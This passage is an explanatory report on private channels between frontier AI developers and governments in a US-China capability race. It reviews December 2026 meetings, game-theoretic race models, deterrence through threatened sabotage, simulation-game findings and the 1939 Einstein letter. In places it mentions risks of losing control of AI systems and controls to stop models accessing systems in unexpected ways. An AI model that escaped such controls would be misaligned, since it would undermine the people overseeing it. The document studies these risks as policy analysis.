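# Private talks between leading AI developers and governments about a dangerous capability race

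## Who talks to whom, and how governments can respond

Private talks between AI developers and governments are unpublished exchanges about the most capable AI systems. They include briefings for ministers, closed meetings, phone calls, confidential tests of unreleased models and unofficial seminars abroad. Only a few companies build these systems, and only a few governments could restrain those companies or take over, copy or attack their work. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. A *private channel* is any regular or occasional route for unpublished exchanges between developers and governments. It is unclear whether these talks make the world safer, because a warning about a dangerous system can persuade a government either to demand caution or to rush to build the system first.

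### The parties in December 2026

On 3 December, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The group included most of the leading American AI developers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and SpaceX makes Grok. Nvidia was there chiefly because it designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models.

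These companies deal with several parts of the US government that have different jobs. One is the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI stands for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability), as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Force will also reach out to AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Clayton's two roles put him in a position to see both company disclosures and foreign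 intelligence.

The Department of Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and administers export controls on chips. The Department of Justice announced its own task force in November. It organises criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

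The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, tests models but has no legal power to block a release. The European Union has stronger laws but fewer frontier developers based there. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

China's main AI developers are the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes them as inventive but poor, with the six leading companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and most of the six letting anyone download their best models for free. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that Chinese developers also have close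 ties to the state and must assist it whenever it asks. An American official who talks to a Chinese laboratory should therefore assume that Beijing can learn what was said.

### What a capability race is

In a *capability race*, developers or states hurry to build more capable AI than their rivals, which gives them reason to cut precautions. Suppose developer A believes it leads developer B by six months. A's new model fails a safety test, and a proper repair would take four months. By A's estimate, the repair would still leave it two months ahead, but A could lose the lead if B is closer than it thinks. So A applies a quick patch and releases the model. B sees only the release, concludes that A is speeding up, and shortens its own tests. Reliable information about B's progress might have persuaded A to make the full repair, but it could just as easily have made A hurry.

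The gap between the United States and China is about as large as the one in this example. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded, as many do, that "every month counts."

A delay by American AI companies would not necessarily shrink their lead over Chinese ones by the same amount. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (a practice called *distillation*), adopt efficiencies that American companies have already proven, and pick up ideas from published research. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind rather than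 six or seven. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from following, which is hard to measure from outside.

No one has established how large a lead would be enough, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer. China's intentions are also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American sprint could provoke such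 a race, with three dangers: a rival may overtake the US, fear of a shifting balance of power may start a war, and people may lose control of the systems. If they are right about China, the race is partly based on a mistaken belief that private talks might correct.

### What each side knows

Developers are the first to know what their unreleased models can do. A company can use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and every delay for safety testing lengthens the period in which outsiders must rely on what the company tells them. Developers also know how much computing power their next model will get and how much of the research they intend to hand to AI. ChinaTalk's main scenario for a slowdown would restrict both of these inputs, so a government that wanted to slow development would have to learn about them from the companies.

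At the December meeting, the companies agreed to announce, by the end of the month, a process for internal controls meant to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They also agreed to hire outside auditors. Until those auditors start work, a company's own staff may be the only people who know that a test went badly or a control failed.

A company has commercial reasons to keep such a failure quiet, and the American arrangement may add a legal one. The Justice Department's task force, which is to develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, talks to the same White House body that invites companies to come forward. A frontier developer's lawyer could reasonably worry that a frank admission would reach prosecutors.

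Governments hold different secrets from developers. They collect intelligence on foreign laboratories, and they know which controls they are preparing and which companies they are investigating. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, included public annexes on state support for Chinese developers and on Zhipu's relationship with the Chinese military's cyber force, followed by a classified annex. Governments also keep their plans for retaliation secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for an American strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. It proposes a detailed, largely classified framework for officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. A developer whose data centre might be the target would see only the public statement.

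Governments do not always know more about foreign rivals than AI developers do. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, and so did many leading American developers. AI Frontiers cites the episode as a sign that American intelligence had not given proper warning.

Some judgements need knowledge from both companies and governments. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can look for suspicious use in their own records, while intelligence agencies may be better placed to trace who ordered it. After the December meeting, the White House said the government's assessment was that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Judging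 how exposed the country is also requires understanding both the discoveries and the systems it relies on.

### What a government can do once warned

The mildest response is for a body such as CAISI or UK AISI to test a model before release, under terms that are mostly not public. Testing makes the government less dependent on the developer's claims, but someone still has to decide what to do about a bad result.

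A government can also restrict AI by delaying a release at home or controlling exports. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, and export controls on chips aim to preserve that advantage. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months, and that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation are among the pressures on them. Restrictions like these slow the rival but do not by themselves make the leader more careful.

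More drastically, governments could fund a national project or take over a private one. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that one central project can impose safeguards and guard its secrets better than several competing companies, but they still rate the risks of war, losing control of the AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Part of the danger is how other countries would see the project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes foreign governments that fear the United States would use a lead in AI to threaten their countries' survival, and that may be tempted into conflict to prevent it.

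Barnett and Scher prefer negotiation with the rival. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. They rate this approach as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for authoritarian lock-in. These ratings are their own judgement. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, and they concede that the plan is difficult to implement. It would also need *verification*, any way for one party to check that another does what it says.

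### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a further response, which they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. They named it after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which a state that strikes first suffers a devastating strike in return. MAIM is meant to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence, because any state that tried could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

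Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the reasoning into three claims, taking the United States as leader and China as the state that threatens:

1. Chinese leaders expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
2. Given that fear, China sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months. It could start with cyberattacks on training runs and climb, in the extreme, to missile or nuclear strikes.
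3. Given the sabotage, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney puts rough odds of 70%, 60% and 60% on the three, each assuming the ones before it, which gives about 25% for all three together. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a series of individually likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critic from the research organisation RAND doubts that the basic threat is credible at all.

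For the threat to work, each state must detect dangerous work and respond within its rival's *breakout time*, the time needed to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Barnett and Scher add that security at the leading projects must be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and interfere.

AI Frontiers argues that states would struggle to meet the requirement of seeing a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but they are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek built R1 with far less infrastructure than American models needed, which it credited partly to better algorithms. A state that watches only the hardware may miss a breakthrough until too late. It may also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build more advanced AI, and attack needlessly. More spying may not help,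 because spies who discover a rival's advances can also steal them and speed up their own country's development.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to their critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful work is making those threats stable. Delaney notes that vague red lines can still deter and that small attacks can signal where the lines are. Neither point removes the danger that a state will attack a project that was never a threat, so the proposal still depends on communication. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that deterrence slows anyone down only if the main parties believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. Someone has to communicate that risk, and doing so privately may cause less loss of face than a public ultimatum.

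### The kinds of private channel

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. *Track 1* talks are between officials, *Track 2* talks are between non-officials such as academics, retired generals and laboratory staff, and *Track 1.5* talks include both groups. The table also includes the routes between companies and governments.

| Channel | Who takes part | What passes | Binding? | Before a crisis or after? |
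|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive briefing or call | Company heads, senior officials | Warnings, capability claims, requests | No | Before, if someone chooses to call; often after |
| Meeting on a voluntary accord | Several companies, White House staff | Deadlines, progress on controls | Politically, not legally | Before |
| Pre-release testing | A developer with CAISI or UK AISI | Model access, test results | Terms vary; a bad result need not stop release | Before |
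| Embedded evaluator | An independent assessor with employee-like access inside a company | A working view of internal models and safeguards | Depends on the terms of access | Before and after |
| Incident report required by law | A developer and a regulator such as the EU's AI Office | An account of a serious failure | Yes | After |
| Classified threat briefing | Security agencies, cleared company staff | Intelligence on theft and on rivals | Secrecy rules bind the listeners; advice does not | Both |
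| Track 2 talks | Non-officials from rival countries | Technical ideas, possible red lines | No | Mainly before |
| Track 1.5 talks | Officials and non-officials together | Proposals that governments can disown | No | Mainly before |
| Track 1 talks | Officials of two or more governments | Positions, offers, threats | Only if they end in a binding agreement | Both |
| Incident channel | Designated officials of two governments | Quick notice of a serious AI event | Depends on the agreement; usually a political promise | After an event begins, if the line already exists |

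The clearest legal duty in the table, the incident report, applies only after something has gone wrong. Most of the routes that could work earlier rely on voluntary disclosure, and some carry little more than *cheap talk*, or statements that bind nobody and that the speaker loses nothing by making. If a company head tells a minister that a foreign rival is three months behind, the minister can't tell without some way to check whether the company head is right, mistaken or trying to win a subsidy.

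## How sharing information changes a race

A minister who could check a company's claim about a foreign rival would still have to decide how to respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps with both the checking and the decision. It can show what a private conversation would have to change before either side had a reason to slow down, though it can't predict what a particular government will do.

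### When a promise is enough

Suppose two parties, which could be companies or states, each choose whether to slow down or race without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to the party making the choice.

| | Both slow | It slows, rival races | It races, rival slows | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

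In the *assurance game*, each party does best if both slow and worst if it slows alone. Let p be the probability that one party assigns to its rival slowing. For that party, slowing is worth 4 if the rival slows and 0 if the rival races, for an average of 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the rival slows and 2 if the rival races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two averages are equal when p is 2/3, and slowing is better when p is higher.

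A party that sees a 50% chance that its rival will slow down will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and slowing is worth 2. If a phone call raises its confidence to 70%, slowing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it slows, even though the technology, the law and the penalties haven't changed. Once the listener believes a promise to slow, the speaker also has a reason to keep it, because it gets 4 by slowing alongside its rival and only 3 by racing.

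A promise to slow down is hard to believe because a speaker who doubts the other side, and so plans to race, also has a reason to make it: the speaker gains if the other side slows (a payoff of 3 instead of 2). Suppose the listener starts with an even chance that the rival means to slow. A sincere rival always promises to, and a bluffing rival makes the same promise with probability q. After hearing the promise, the listener should put the chance of sincerity at 1/(1 + q). If every bluffer makes the promise, q is 1 and the chance stays at one half. For the chance to reach 2/3, q must be no higher than one half, so a bluffer would have to stay silent at least half the time.

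When claims are neither binding nor verifiable, a bluffer has no reason to stay silent unless something else deters lying. It might have to face the same officials next month, or there might be a fair chance that an employee will reveal the lie. A party can also make its promise more convincing by doing something that would hurt a bluffer, such as letting an outsider look at its computing records.

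In the *prisoner's dilemma*, even a sincere promise to slow down does not prevent a race. Racing gives a party a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each party therefore does better by racing, whatever it believes its rival will do. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

A penalty for racing can change the choice. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and the penalty is F, the penalty lowers the average payoff from racing by d × F, and racing loses its advantage once that product reaches 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be 2, and if they catch one in ten, it must be 10, which is more than twice the largest prize in the game. Private talks can still be useful because somebody has to negotiate what the inspectors may see and what happens to a cheat, and promises to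 slow down can't replace those terms.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game the developers are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

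If sincere, Hassabis's answer describes the assurance game, because in the prisoner's dilemma a company would carry on even if it knew its rivals had paused. But an executive in the prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to give the same answer, because he would want rivals to believe that he would pause.

### What rivals do with the truth

Neither game includes how far ahead anyone is, which is often the subject of a private briefing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model around it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model has these parts:

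- *Capability* is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between zero and a maximum, µ.
- *Precaution* runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety), and each team chooses its own level. The team with the highest score, capability minus precaution, builds its AI first.
- The winner's precaution is also the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- *Enmity* is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. With enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

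Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; for teams that know only their own; and for teams that know everybody's.

Suppose there are two teams with full information, where the leader takes precaution s and has a lead of L, and the enmity between the teams is e. The trailing team can win only by cutting its precaution to just below s − L, so overtaking is worth about s − L to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The trailing team therefore holds back as long as s − L is no greater than (1 − e) × s, which rearranges to s ≤ L/e. This means the leader can take precaution equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake.

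With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's precaution is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its precaution to 0.6, the trailing team could win with precaution of just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.4 to the trailing team, while letting the leader finish would be worth 0.3. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can take complete precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

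Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9. If it knows only its own capability, the formula for that case gives it a precaution of 0.6. Learning that its rival is 0.2 behind would cut this to 0.4, and learning that the rival is 0.5 behind would raise it to 1. The information does harm, by lowering precaution, when the lead is less than 0.3, and helps when the lead is larger.

Precaution and capability share a scale, so a lead can be measured by how much caution it allows. If complete precautions would delay a release by ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. 80,000 Hours puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at six and a half months. On this reasoning, that lead would allow complete precautions lasting up to 13 months at an enmity of 0.5, but only six and a half months at an enmity of 1. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing. An American developer's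 closest rival may be another American developer, in which case the lead over China is the wrong number to use.

Armstrong and colleagues' best-known finding is about the average danger across all the capabilities that teams might randomly receive. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. A larger µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
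|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the risk. Complete ignorance is safest in every row of the table. A team that has no idea of its own strength can't tell whether it needs to cut corners, and cutting them would make its victory more dangerous. But at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. The researchers acknowledge such exceptions in the body of the paper, though their conclusion is more sweeping.

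The exceptions matter for private talks because developers are no longer completely ignorant of their own capability. In 2013 the three could reasonably say that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of it, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. A frontier developer today has its own test results. A conversation with a rival can move it from knowing only its own position to knowing both, and in the table that step lowers the danger in one case, raises it in two and makes no difference in one.

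Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. With five teams, enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the formulas give a 60% chance of disaster if teams know nothing, 72% if they know their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. The model also assumes that all information is accurate and that teams get it without effort. It leaves out lying, theft and deals, so it covers the effect of accurate knowledge but not whether a conversation would produce any.

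### When the leader can still lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This makes a close rival especially dangerous, because a tiny cut in precaution can decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up for two states but adds luck to the outcome. A parameter called *decisiveness* controls how much a lead counts. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, its chance of winning is 55% at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% at a decisiveness of 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, matching the earlier model.

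Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if those capabilities are far apart but cut precautions to win if they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. Contrary to the earlier warning, then, sharing this information makes most of the modeled races safer.

The effect of sharing information therefore depends a good deal on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with improving an existing technology, and low decisiveness with searching through many untried ideas. Training a bigger version of last year's model looks like improving an existing technology, but building superintelligence may be more like a search if it needs ideas that nobody has had yet. If so, the same disclosure could intensify the race to the next release while easing a race towards a more distant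 invention.

They also argue in their plain-language summary that openness stops a state from wrongly believing it is behind and racing to catch up. Such a correction might be valuable with China, where Rendall and colleagues think an American sprint could provoke a race that Beijing has not yet chosen.

However, a wide gap can also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is another model of risky technology races, in which states must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A state that hates its rival and learns that it is hopelessly behind may gamble because it has little left to protect.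 An American official who tells a Chinese counterpart that China has already lost the race may therefore not calm the situation.

### Seeing a rival stop

All these models treat precaution as a single decision, but real developers repeatedly decide whether to go further while watching one another. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. More advanced technology earns more profit but brings a growing risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. The risk comes only from development, so once both firms stop, they can keep earning from what they have already built.

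At first each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, because a little more progress adds more to profit than to danger. Later the danger grows until each firm would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too.

Competing firms still go further than a firm without a serious rival would. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms could reach about 3.5. The danger per unit of time is nearly twice as great at the higher level.

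Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that when one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random lag. During the lag, the rival keeps improving, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the risk of disaster continues. If the average lag is long enough, a firm can expect to do worse by stopping first at every stage, and both firms may race forever. If they do, disaster is certain to happen eventually, even though both would have stopped if they could have observed each other without delay.

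Shorter detection lags rule out the endless race, but each firm then wants to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The firms overshoot the safe stopping point by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the average lag. This suggests that an agreement between laboratories should give as much attention to the speed of detection as to its accuracy, since an inspection that proves a violation a year later may come too late to make anyone stop.

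Fudenberg and Koh also examine the effect of trust by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling trust, the firms may stop at once or race for ever, and either outcome is self-sustaining. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Private talks could plausibly do the most good at middling trust, where the firms have a safe option but need to settle on it together.

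Better monitoring can backfire when the two sides trust each other only moderately. Faster detection reduces what each side loses by waiting for the other to stop first, so a modest improvement can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early. Only a larger improvement restores it. A verification system that is good enough to make waiting attractive but too slow to reassure either side could leave both worse off than before.

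Firms in this model can't fake a stop, can't restart after stopping, and never receive a false signal that a rival has stopped. A real laboratory could announce a halt but continue on hidden chips, or resume a month later. The model also allows only full speed or a permanent stop, whereas the laboratories have recently proposed *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing down without stopping.

### Doubt about what is possible

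Another kind of uncertainty, about whether superintelligence can be built, may make restraint easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which pausing removes. The best choice depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI and how uncertain it is that superintelligence can be built. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses no more in a disaster than the value of its own success. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can lose far more, as it would if the AI destroyed civilisation.

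The results fall into four "worlds". In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause because racing looks irrational. In *Trust*, both prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to pause, as in the assurance game. In *Preemption*, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one version of this. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake. A private promise of restraint from the leader could make a joint pause possible in Trust, but in Subversion the laggard would learn from the same promise that it had a chance to overtake.

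Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes pausing rational in a wider range of conditions. States that are confident it can be built can also be confident about what racing will achieve, so the leader expects to win and the laggard grows desperate. Racing looks like a worse gamble when neither is sure that there is anything to win. Lowering the winner's advantage has a similar effect.

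When a company briefs a minister on a startling new model, the demonstration makes superintelligence look more achievable, which favours racing. It may also make loss of control look more likely or more terrible, which favours a pause. If the company shows only the model's capability and leaves out its failed safety tests, the minister gets only the information that favours racing.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. The authors chose the 15% figure themselves, basing it loosely on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe. The model also assumes that a pause is completely safe. They note that problems with verification might prevent a pause, but they leave secret cheating out of the main analysis,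 so the room for a pause is probably smaller than they calculate.

### Who would volunteer the truth?

A model in which the players are simply given information doesn't explain why anyone would share it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) addresses this question for commercial research. In its model, two firms must solve a first problem, which may be impossible, before they can start on a final product. A firm that solves it can publish the solution and collect a reward, but publishing lets its rival start on the final product too.

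If a firm succeeds early, it publishes, because its rival is unlikely to give up soon and might claim a share of the reward. If it succeeds later, it keeps quiet and hopes that the rival, seeing no progress, will decide the problem is impossible and quit. If it goes long enough without success, it quits.

If AI developers behaved as Song and Zhao's result describes, a government that relied on voluntary disclosure would hear about early breakthroughs and miss later ones. It would have reason to be careful about interpreting silence, because it could not tell a laboratory that had found nothing from one that was hiding a success. However, Song and Zhao did not study AI, and a private warning to a government is different from a patent.

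Offering something in return can lead to more disclosure. *The IAEA Solution* takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use civilian nuclear technology. The paper examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the bargain than by breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcer. The shared discoveries would be useful in themselves, which makes them harder to fake than a promise.

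### What people do in a simulated race

These models assume that the parties calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people in a simulated race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round.

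The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, on top of smaller payments each round. A winner who had made Unsafe choices risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose Unsafe half the time.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the opening round. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but 56% of choices were Unsafe in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, 64% were Unsafe. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk, a choice among six gambles, didn't predict who would play Unsafe.

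The data supported neither prediction, so the researchers searched for other patterns, the clearest of which was imitation. In their simpler statistical models, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The model they had planned in advance showed a weaker link that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. That may be partly because players who often choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead.

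The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's visible behaviour than that they panic when they fall behind. It offers almost no evidence about secrecy, because players could see their opponent's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. They also had no way to make promises. The stakes were a bonus of at most £5, and players earned more per round when both chose Unsafe (2 points each) than when both chose Safe (1 point each). A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the game lacked the shared disaster that gives real developers a reason to slow down together.

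Simulation games allow negotiation, spying and lies, which the experiment leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which players play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Between September 2020 and July 2024, three senior facilitators oversaw 43 games totalling almost 200 hours. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement then questioned them about what they had seen.

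The facilitators recalled that companies usually fell into a race. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. Governments reacted slowly and were often still dealing with the previous generation of AI when the next arrived. The losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

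Players found it difficult to cooperate, and usually did so only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators also came to see it as critical to assure rival states that they would keep their autonomy. Diplomats could discuss that assurance in private long before anyone agreed on technical limits.

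These are the recollections of three people who helped run the game, which is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The games had no comparison group, so they can't show how often a real agreement would fail. Players may also lie more freely than officials would, because breaking a promise has no consequences for them after the session ends. A real chief executive who misleads a minister risks an investigation, a lost contract or a leak, and has to weigh those risks against the interests of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

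## The physicists' private approaches of 1939 and 1944

Historians can trace two private approaches of the Second World War from first draft to final result because governments have since opened their files. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb.

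### A letter about a German bomb

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In such a reaction, each atomic event sets off more than one other, so the energy released grows explosively. He kept the idea quiet because he saw its military use. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and within weeks other physicists had thought of a chain reaction too. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard pressed them not to publish, but that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie did so in March and April 1939. A week after his second article, a secret meeting on fission took place in Germany, and the war office began a nuclear project.

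Szilard had good reason to worry about Germany but no way to reach the president. EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt* describes how he travelled to Long Island to enlist Einstein, the most famous scientist alive, who was on holiday there. Einstein first wrote to the Belgian ambassador, whom he knew, but nothing came of it. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt and agreed to deliver a letter by hand.

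Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August, and Einstein signed it. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, asked the administration for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". His evidence about Germany, in the closing paragraph transcribed in *Einstein Letter* (1939), was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. Both facts were consistent with a bomb programme, but also with a government hoarding a useful metal and physicists following up an exciting discovery.

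Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, nearly six weeks after the war began. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and provided $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

### What the British findings added

US spending doesn't fit very well with the usual account, given in the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), that the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on atomic work in the three years before it made a major commitment, and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

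British scientists did more to bring about that commitment. The Americans had been considering a bomb that used slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. Such a bomb would have fizzled because heat would have driven the uranium apart before the reaction could finish. The British realised that a bomb needed fast neutrons and sent Washington their main study, the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed it without showing it to his scientists.

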